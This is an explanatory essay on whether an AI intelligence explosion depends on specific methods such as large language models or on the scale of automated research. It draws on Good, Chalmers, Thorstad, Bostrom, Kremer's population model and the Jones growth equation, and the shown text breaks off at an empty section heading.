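# Does an intelligence explosion depend on particular AI methods or on the scale of research?

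## What an intelligence explosion is and what it might depend on

In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) systems speed up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. AI systems take over the work of improving AI, the improved systems do that work better or faster, and the cycle repeats. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen and what it would require. One view is that it requires a particular technique, either the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT or a successor not yet invented. Another is that it requires research on a much larger scale, and that any technique would be enough if it produced AI systems that could do the research.

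### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and later writers still quote his version of it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human. Good left the next step implicit. Since humans designed this machine, a better designer could produce a better machine, which would be a better designer still, and so on. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

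Good's premises all concern what the machine can do rather than how it works. He told readers he would offer no blueprint, and he didn't use his opinions about method in the argument. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a vast artificial neural network, with many parts working at once, and that it would learn from reward and punishment much as a child does. A little earlier, Good (1962) had been unsure whether programming alone might suffice or whether the machine would need something like the structure of a brain. In 1965 he still allowed that his guess about the neural network might be wrong, and he wrote of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

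Good thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, so some discovery would have to come first. But he also thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could get ultraintelligence by spending twice as much, which would make the last step depend on scale.

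Good's argument is weaker on speed. It gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but not to expect the improvements to stay as large or come as quickly. If each machine were only slightly better than the last and took longer to design, Good's premises could all be true and progress would still be slow. Good also assumed a more capable machine than the loop requires, since one that surpassed people at AI research alone would be enough to start it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes a loop in which AI systems increase the effective number of AI researchers, and this larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

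### AI research, compute and language models

AI research turns people's work, ideas, computing power and data into better AI systems. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Denain, Kwon and Ho (2026) divide the work at a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, including watching a training run for faults and restoring it when something goes wrong. They add that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like this list. For example, an AI system doing research may never need to write a memo summarising its results if it has another way to pass them on.

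Compute means computing power. Training compute is used to build a model, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run the finished model for users. *Our latest work*, a listing from the research institute Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Better algorithms, data and training techniques let a model reach the same capabilities with less computation, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Developers once trained models mostly on internet text and examples written by people, but they now also use material generated by other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists generating training data among the routine uses of AI in AI development, along with writing training code and designing hardware.

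Most of today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and have it predict the next one. After each prediction, a training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct token more probable. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text teaches the network a lot about language and the subjects people write about. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, often by having a computer check its answers and rewarding the correct ones.

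Most LLMs use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. In a step called attention, a transformer calculates how much weight to give the other tokens around each token and blends in information from them accordingly, so the word "river" in a sentence changes how the network represents the word "bank". Older language networks worked through a text one word after another. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. According to Chan and colleagues, the transformer improves performance a lot when training compute is high and relatively little when it is low, so even for this one invention it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the method and how much from the scale.

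### A laboratory with a million new researchers

Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers gains a million artificial ones, meaning AI systems that can each do the work of a competent member of its staff. Published estimates make that number more plausible than it may sound. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's models could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day, and divides this by the number of tokens that correspond to one person's working day. Basing that number on the speed of human thought gives about 80 million workers. Basing it on the tokens that a model uses for software tasks of known length gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The leading laboratories together had on the order of 10,000 employees at the time. Chan and colleagues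 used token counts from a test of AI research skills to estimate a range of 2 million to 200 million for a single company.

A million is therefore towards the cautious end. But both estimates are based on the computing power that existing systems use, and those systems cannot do everything a researcher does. If a good enough artificial researcher used ten times as many tokens for a day's work, the laboratory could run only a tenth as many researchers.

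Headcount in the example grows about a thousandfold. Research effort, meaning headcount adjusted for productivity, grows that much only if the artificial researchers are as productive as the human ones. If they were a hundredth as productive, the million would add the equivalent of 10,000 people. It is also unclear whether multiplying headcount by productivity captures differences in quality, since, as Chan and colleagues point out, even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

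Unlike a million newly hired people, the artificial researchers can increase their own number through their research. If they find a way to run the same AI systems on half the compute, the laboratory can run two million of them on the chips it already has. If the 1,000 human researchers made the same discovery, their product would be cheaper to run, but there would still be only 1,000 of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI does all of the research, the current pace of efficiency gains alone would multiply the artificial workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which economists try to measure with growth models.

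### Explosions with and without new chips

The laboratory in the example improves its software (its algorithms, data and code) without adding chips. If that is enough to cause an intelligence explosion, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. AI might also speed up the supply of compute. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two more feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. The paper predicts that the software loop will probably start first, followed by chip design and then chip production, with each adding to the ones before it. This gives three kinds of explosion, driven by software alone, by software and chip design, or by all three.

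| Kind of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model (about 3 months) | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Adapting factories and making the new chips (many months) | About 75% | About 10¹⁸ times |
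| Full-stack | All of this, and the physical work of chip production | Building new factories (years) | About 90% | About 10²³ times, with energy captured on Earth |

Effective compute here means compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Forethought calls these figures very rough, and the odds don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. The odds are judgements about whether progress would speed up after full automation, and they don't cover when that automation might arrive.

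The three kinds rely on new ideas to different degrees. In a software explosion the chips are fixed, so every gain must come from better software, and the million researchers have to share computing time with their own experiments. A full-stack explosion can grow with hardly any new ideas if robots can build robots and everything else that a chip factory needs, because twice as many robots can then build twice as much. The difficulty is developing such robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. Most of the recent debate concerns the software kind, because a laboratory can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas new hardware takes years of construction and manufacturing.

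### What "depends on" can mean

People who ask whether an intelligence explosion depends on LLMs may have any of four questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

They may be asking whether LLMs are necessary. LLMs are necessary only if no other technique could produce the million artificial researchers, so the laboratory's use of LLMs doesn't show that they are. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that any method of producing intelligence would work if it is "extendible", meaning that people or machines can keep improving the method to produce more intelligence.

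LLMs are sufficient if the laboratory would reach an intelligence explosion using them and the chips and data it can get, without another equally important invention. They could be necessary but not sufficient, for example if the million researchers improved LLMs for a year and then ran out of improvements to make. If another technique would also have worked, LLMs are not necessary, even if they are sufficient.

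A method can also start an intelligence explosion and then fall out of use. The first million researchers might be LLMs that discover a better design within months and hand the work over to very different systems. This is close to what Good expected of his later machines. The explosion would have begun with LLMs, but it would be misleading to say that it ran on them, and another method might have started it instead.

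Lastly, a method may affect only the speed of progress. A technique that halves the cost of running each artificial researcher lets the laboratory run two million of them instead of one million, which speeds up progress but doesn't change its nature. Such a method can still be necessary for an intelligence explosion, because speed is part of the definition. If the laboratory would make ten years of progress in ten months with a certain method but would need six years without it, progress without the method would be too slow to count as an intelligence explosion.

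### The two positions

With these senses separated, the main positions can take a more exact form.

Method claim: there is a particular method without which no intelligence explosion will happen, however much research effort goes into AI by other means.

The research-effort claim is that once AI systems can do AI research about as well as people can, the resulting growth in research effort is enough to cause an intelligence explosion, whatever method produced the systems.

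One version of the method claim is about LLMs, and another is about a method yet to be developed. The research-effort claim is stronger than what most of its sympathisers assert. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues only that automated research *could* overcome diminishing returns. But the systems it discusses fit the claim well, because they are defined by their ability to handle the whole cycle of AI development, from framing a question to training the new model, regardless of how they are built.

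Both claims can be true, although people often present them as rivals. Suppose that only LLMs can supply the laboratory with artificial researchers. The method claim is then correct, because without LLMs the laboratory has only its 1,000 people. The research-effort claim may also be correct, because it applies only once the artificial researchers exist, however they were created. In that case, the method creates the researchers and their number drives the acceleration. One could check this by imagining a second laboratory that has the same method but only enough chips for 100 artificial researchers. If its progress barely quickened, while progress accelerated sharply at a laboratory that had obtained a million artificial researchers by some other technique, the number of researchers would be driving the acceleration.

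The claims conflict when an intelligence explosion requires a method that the artificial researchers do not yet have. A defender of the method claim can say that the million researchers would refine the existing kind of AI until the gains ran out, and get no further. A defender of the research-effort claim will reply that AI research includes looking for new methods, and that a million researchers should find the missing one sooner than 1,000 would. They disagree about whether researchers who lack some ability can discover the method that would supply it. If they can, the need for a new method only delays the explosion, but otherwise adding another million researchers will not help.

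## Routes to an explosion without language models

Most arguments for an intelligence explosion predate LLMs. The people who made them had to work out what a method must be able to do to cause one, without knowing which method it would be. They also took seriously some routes that involve no AI. One of them, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, thought in 1993 that the Internet might cause an explosion before AI did.

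### Chalmers's three premises

The most careful of these arguments is by David Chalmers. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers rebuilt Good's reasoning as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He distinguished human-level AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person, from two stronger kinds. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

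1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each of Chalmers's premises assumes that no war, shortage of resources, decision to stop or other obstacle prevents people or machines from building what they can. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades, though he thought "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps. On the longer timescales, his argument is as weak as Good's about how fast an explosion would be.

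Chalmers gave two arguments for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and a simulation that behaved intelligently would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. Chalmers later put less weight on the argument from evolution. *The Singularity: A Reply* discusses a problem that Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who asks about it must live where it did, so its evolution on Earth may be poor evidence that the process is easy to repeat.

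Neither argument identifies the technique that will succeed, but Chalmers thought someone would have to find one. He regarded software, not hardware, as the main obstacle to human-level AI, and wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to the right algorithms.

### What makes a method extendible

If a method could reach human-level AI but go no further, there would be no reason to expect AI+ soon after. Chalmers therefore argues that human-level AI will come from an extendible method, meaning one that is easy to improve. Such a method would lead almost automatically to AI+. The hard part is showing that human-level AI would come from an extendible method, and Chalmers goes through the candidates.

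Human reproduction is the standard way of making human-level intelligence, but without something like genetic engineering, parents can't improve the process in a way that would make their children geniuses.

Programs that people write by hand seem a more promising route to an explosion. Chalmers doubted that anyone would reach human-level AI this way, but he thought that if someone did, programmers could probably improve the program, as they can improve nearly everything they write. Programmers often improve a program by making it faster or more reliable, though, and they could do that for years without making it more intelligent.

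The case for machine learning is more convincing. A learning system gets its abilities from data or experience, so its developers can improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. The same goes for artificial evolution, in which developers repeatedly vary a population of programs and keep the best. LLMs are one kind of machine learning, but the reasoning applies equally to a system that learns without any text, by acting in a simulated world.

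The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough, because he relies on it only for the step from human-level AI to AI+. After that he expects the systems to invent new methods, and he doubts that any single method would lead all the way to AI++. If he is right, LLMs could start an intelligence explosion even if they stopped improving soon after overtaking the best human researchers.

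### Brain emulation as a test case

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into a computer. Bostrom described the procedure in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article in The Conversation that followed his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Technicians would freeze the brain, cut it into thin slices and feed the slices through an array of microscopes. Software would map the neurons' connections from the images, and a computer would run this map together with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Bostrom thought this would require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

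Suppose the laboratory with 1,000 researchers makes such a copy of its best one. A more accurate scan would make the copy more like the original, but no cleverer than it. Chalmers therefore concluded that emulation alone will not lead to AI+. The laboratory could still run a million copies, or run one copy a hundred times faster than a living brain, so that it did a century of thinking in a year. Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. But running copies in these ways would greatly increase research effort, and might compress years of AI progress into months even if no copy was cleverer than the original researcher.

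Emulation comes close to isolating the effect of scale, because the copies start with the abilities of an existing researcher. If progress accelerated, the initial cause would be their number and speed. The copies could also look for an extendible method, and Chalmers expects that they would be a great help in finding one.

Bostrom saw more room for improvement in the emulations themselves. In a passage of his book that AI Impacts republished as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he notes that researchers could add neurons to one area of an emulated cortex, or make the existing ones more excitable, and see what happened. Nobody knows whether any of these changes would increase intelligence, but if some did, emulation combined with editing would be an extendible method after all.

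### Proportional gains

To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose an AI system is 10% more intelligent than its designer. If the thesis holds, it can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and after *n* generations intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ, passing 100 times the original level at the 49th generation. If each gain is instead half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), every machine still designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

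Proportional gains could also come slowly. If each generation, the time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build, took three months, which is Forethought's figure for training a new model, 49 generations would take about 12 years. Chalmers counts on faster hardware to shorten this time. He describes the "speed explosion", an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put forward in 1985, in which AI systems design computer chips and double their own speed with every two years of work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Physical limits would end the process before then, but perhaps not until computers were far faster than brains.

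Chalmers's argument needs the proportionality thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. The thesis would be hard to believe if it had to hold for every possible system forever. The quantity that grows could also be programming ability rather than general intelligence, provided that better programmers can build still better ones and that other important abilities improve along with programming ability.

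His evidence for the thesis is weaker than his reasoning. He mentions Alan Turing, who he thinks was only somewhat better at design than an average person. He suggests that this small difference determined whether Turing designed a computer or nothing of importance.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the Turing example is a poor guide to what happens after many rounds of improvement, because it comes from the early history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries, Thorstad argues, were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems. Restating the example in terms of design ability alone doesn't solve the problem, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything. These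 criticisms succeed, and they leave little evidence for the proportionality thesis, though they don't show that it is false.

Thorstad also has general reasons to doubt that AI could improve at an accelerating rate for long. He thinks such a strong claim starts out improbable and needs equally strong evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easy fish first and then wait longer and longer for the next one. Artificial researchers would also find each discovery harder to make than the last. Chalmers could accept all of this. If each discovery increased research capacity, discoveries could still come at a growing rate, as long as capacity grew faster than the difficulty of making them. Neither philosopher supplies the numbers needed to tell whether AI research works this way.

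Another objection is that bottlenecks would limit the speedup. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process almost instantaneous and the remaining tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Such a limit would rule out the growth Thorstad has in mind, which would make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The objection is weaker against the claim that years of AI progress could take months, since research that went ten times faster would get through ten years of progress in one year.

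Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

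The chess and Go results depend on the choice of scale. Both games use Elo ratings, in which each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had noticed that if his own argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. An intelligence explosion depends on how much sooner the next improvement in AI arrives, and game ratings are only indirect evidence of that.

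Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's account, in which the rate of improvement equals the design effort going into AI divided by how hard AI is to improve. If effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If each gain also makes the next one easier, growth is faster still. In Bostrom's example of this, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom based his assumption of falling difficulty on a supposed record of regular doublings from roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort going into chip research rose steeply just to keep the doublings going.

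Well before Thorstad wrote, Chalmers offered a fallback argument that even if algorithms were already close to their limit, greater speed and numbers might be nearly enough. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and thought it would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. This argument does not need the proportionality thesis, and it applies to any method whose products can run fast and in large numbers. Bottlenecks remain a problem for it, though, because physicists who thought a million times faster would still have had to wait for uranium.

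### Vinge's and Bostrom's routes

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways technology might create greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become intelligent in their own right. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman mind. The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought the first three depended largely on better hardware, and he used the hardware trend to predict superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers considered hardware trends a bad guide because he thought AI lacked the right algorithms.

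Vinge called the network and interface routes "intelligence amplification" and thought them probably much easier than AI, because human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems. He suggested that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks in any written intelligence test in 1993. If so, such pairings were already superhuman by one measure, yet no explosion followed. This is probably because a better workstation helps its user but doesn't produce more users, who still take decades to raise and educate.

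*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, lists his five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, the enhancement of human biology, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, he considered interfaces unlikely to produce superintelligence but thought biological enhancement might produce a weak form. Better brains and better organisations would matter mostly because they would help people develop AI or emulation.

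In The Conversation, Bostrom divided the AI route further. Developers might borrow principles from the brain without copying it in detail, or derive a design mathematically from first principles. They might also rely on brute computing power, for example by evolving programs on an enormous scale, so that hardware partly makes up for a lack of understanding. The extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that would be superintelligent with enough computing power. It is physically impossible to supply that much, so in practice even the brute-force route requires a method that uses computing power reasonably well.

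These routes differ in how quickly people could copy the resulting minds, speed them up and improve them.

| Route | Fast copying | Faster thinking | Repeated improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological enhancement | No | Limited by the speed of neurons | Possible, but slow if each round takes a human generation |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Only the devices | Only the computer's share of the work | The devices can improve, but the brain remains a limit |
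| Networks and organisations | Only the software | Faster communication, but not faster members | Yes, through better tools and organisation |
| Brain emulation | Yes | Yes, on fast enough hardware | Uncertain without editing the brain |
| Hand-written programs | Yes | Yes | Probably, if anyone can write one |
| Machine learning and artificial evolution | Yes | Yes | Yes, through better algorithms and more learning |

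The table reflects large physical differences between brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor completes about two billion cycles, according to the passage that AI Impacts republished. Software can also make as many exact copies of itself as the available hardware can hold, whereas humans are born helpless and without their parents' knowledge. Bostrom expected some AI systems to share memories by exchanging files, but he did not expect the first brain emulations to do so, because they would not store what they know in a common format.

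### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom classified superintelligence by what it can do as well as by how people might build it. *Superintelligence 5*, another reading guide, summarises the three kinds he distinguished by ability. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together achieve far more than any of them could alone. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, just as people can do work that other animals cannot.

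Emulation could produce faster minds and more of them, but not obviously better ones. Speed is usually more useful than numbers. The guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the Internet. Someone working ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so a fast enough mind would have time to work out how to build a better one.

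Vinge expected less from speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight, and suggested that it might have to be rewired first. He and Bostrom can both be right if speed helps only above some threshold of intelligence. An emulated AI researcher running at high speed could look for ways to build a better mind, which an emulated dog could not do.

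An intelligence explosion requires a method that produces systems able to do AI research. People or the systems themselves must then be able to multiply, accelerate or improve those systems much faster than anyone can raise and train human researchers. This rules out ordinary reproduction, and biological enhancement could at most be a first stage. Emulation, hand-written programs and several kinds of machine learning might all qualify, though Chalmers's argument includes no estimate of what any of them would cost or which would be ready first. To show that LLMs are necessary, someone would have to show that all these alternatives fail.

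## How more researchers can produce accelerating progress

The case for the research-effort claim begins with human history. The economist Michael Kremer argued in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) that a slow version of the loop operated long before computers. More people had more ideas, the resulting technology let the land feed more people, and the larger population had still more ideas.

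### A million years of population growth

Kremer's simplest model assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Twice as many people therefore make twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them, because one farmer's use of the plough doesn't stop another from using the same idea. The model also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history, when technology improved, the population grew until people were about as poor as before. Together, these assumptions imply that the population's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size. That is faster than exponential growth, in which the percentage stays the same.

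Kremer tested this against estimates of world population going back a million years. Some of them are below.

| Year | World population (millions) | Yearly growth in the period that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

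Between 1500 and 1960 the population grew about sevenfold and its growth rate rose about eightfold, close to what the model predicts. The fit is looser in earlier periods, and there were long setbacks, such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. The figures from before 200 BC come from archaeology rather than censuses, so they could be badly wrong. But growth was so slow then that even a large proportional error would hardly change the pattern.

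Kremer found evidence against the possibility that technology accelerated only because it made its own improvement easier, with population merely following. For that explanation to match the population record, technology's growth rate should have risen eightfold when technology doubled after the Second World War, but nothing close to that increase occurred.

### Regions that lost contact

A more direct test compares societies that could not learn from one another. Modern countries are unsuitable because they can use technology invented elsewhere, which is why Belgium is rich despite its small population. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If population drives invention, the largest region, which presumably started with the most people,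 should have had the most advanced technology when European ships restored contact some 11,500 years later.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | The most advanced of the four |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
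| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | No boomerangs, spear-throwers or fire-making |

The Tasmanians even lost the ability to make bone tools, which archaeologists have found that their ancestors had. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technological progress were unrelated to initial population, there would have been a 1 in 120 chance that ranking the five regions by technology would put them in order of size.

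Five cases are very few, and a large landmass has advantages besides a larger population, such as a greater variety of plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the densities less well than the ranking. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted about a sixth of the density in the table for the Americas. The comparison is good evidence that larger connected populations progress faster, but not that progress rises in exact proportion to their size.

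### Why the acceleration ended

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve into the future and concluded, presumably as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The acceleration ended in the 1960s, when population growth peaked at about 2% a year and began to fall.

Kremer attributes the slowdown in population growth to rising incomes. There is a limit to how fast a population can grow, so when technology began improving faster than the population could keep up, income per person rose. While people were poor, higher incomes made the population grow faster, but beyond a certain level of income, richer societies had fewer children. Economists have suggested several reasons, including the higher value of parents' time and the spread of education.

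So the loop broke because better technology stopped producing more people, though more people could still produce more ideas. In AI, the corresponding step is from better software to more artificial researchers, which doesn't depend on anyone wanting children. This step could also fail, for instance if a company used all the capacity freed by better software to serve paying customers.

### The Jones model

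Kremer's simplest model has another fault. If technology grew in proportion to the number of people working on it, growth should have sped up as rich countries employed more and more researchers. Charles Jones, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), showed that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, and he proposed a version of the model in which it no longer holds. People who study intelligence explosions usually write Jones's equation like this:

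dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

In this setting, A is the quality of AI software, such as how efficiently it uses compute, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The duplication parameter, λ, describes how much adding parallel researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results. Better communication might raise λ.

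The difficulty parameter, β, describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = δR^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year, however good it already is. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts that percentage by about a quarter. For any β above 0, the yearly percentage gain of a fixed-size team shrinks as the software improves.

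A laboratory with human researchers has to keep hiring to keep A growing at a steady rate, because R^λ must rise as fast as A^β. A then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of R, and this ratio is called the returns to research effort, r. If r is 2, for example, a laboratory that doubles its staff every four years can double the quality of its software every two years. Progress is then exponential, but it doesn't accelerate, because the rate of hiring determines how fast the software improves.

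Suppose that AI systems now do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many of them, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with kA, where k is a constant, gives:

growth rate of A = cA^(λ−β)

The constant c combines δ and k. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling of A takes less time than the last. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer. λ and β are equal when r is 1, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

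The example below sets λ at 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time from one doubling to the next | 13% less | None | 15% more |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Sixth doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 1.5 months | 6 months | 24 months |
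| First ten doublings together | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |

With β at 0.4, the acceleration is mild at first. The first ten doublings, which improve the software about a thousandfold, take nearly three years instead of the five they would take at a steady pace. But each doubling takes less time than the last, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is only about 46 months. At that point the equation gives an infinite value for A, much as von Foerster's did for population. Something has to stop the process before then, so the equation is useful for judging whether progress would speed up but not how far it would go.

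Progress can also accelerate at very different rates for the same r, because the change in doubling time from one doubling to the next depends on λ minus β rather than on their ratio. If λ were 1.5 and β were 1, r would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 29% less time than the last instead of 13% less.

Chalmers and Thorstad disagreed about whether AI could keep improving itself as improvements became harder to find. In this model, the answer depends on whether β is smaller than λ. Much of their dispute is therefore a question of measuring β and λ, but only if the equation describes AI research fairly well.

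### What the equation assumes about methods

The equation has no term for the AI method, so the algebra is the same for neural networks, language models and brain emulation. This doesn't establish the research-effort claim, because the choice of method can affect every constant in the equation. One method might produce artificial researchers that need a tenth as much compute, which would make k ten times larger. Another might run out of easy improvements early, and so have a high β.

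Some kinds of algorithm have improved much faster than others. Forethought cites an analysis of many classes of algorithm, most of them unrelated to AI, over several decades. On problems with very large datasets, nearly half of the classes hardly became more efficient, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. A million researchers working only on an algorithm from the first group might achieve very little.

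Keeping β constant also assumes that when researchers exhaust the present method, they will find the next one with about the usual effort. This is reasonable if changes of method are larger examples of ordinary discoveries. Forethought suggests, for instance, that artificial researchers who were short of compute might abandon machine learning for systems they could design without training. But if the next method requires an insight that existing systems cannot reach, β would rise sharply, and estimates from earlier years would not predict the increase. A defender of the method claim can therefore accept all the algebra but deny that β will stay constant.

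The equation also combines two kinds of improvement in a single number. Software can improve by needing less compute to run, which gives the laboratory more researchers, or by becoming more capable, which gives it better ones. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to weigh these against each other. When they make R proportional to A, they assume that a gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers. The gain is worth more than that if some problems require ability that extra researchers can't replace.

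### Ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence that β is above 0 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. In every case, effort was rising while research productivity fell. Their main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

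Thorstad used this kind of evidence to argue against an intelligence explosion. But r can be well above 1 even when research is getting much harder. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years for four decades, it doubled 20 times, so r for chips would be nearly 5. Forethought gives similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for the chips used in AI, though it warns that both may be too high.

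An r above 1 causes acceleration only when the technology itself supplies the research effort. Better chips helped chip designers work faster, but companies still had to hire the designers. If better chips had automatically created more designers, chip progress would have accelerated enormously, because its r was 5.

### Estimates of r for AI software

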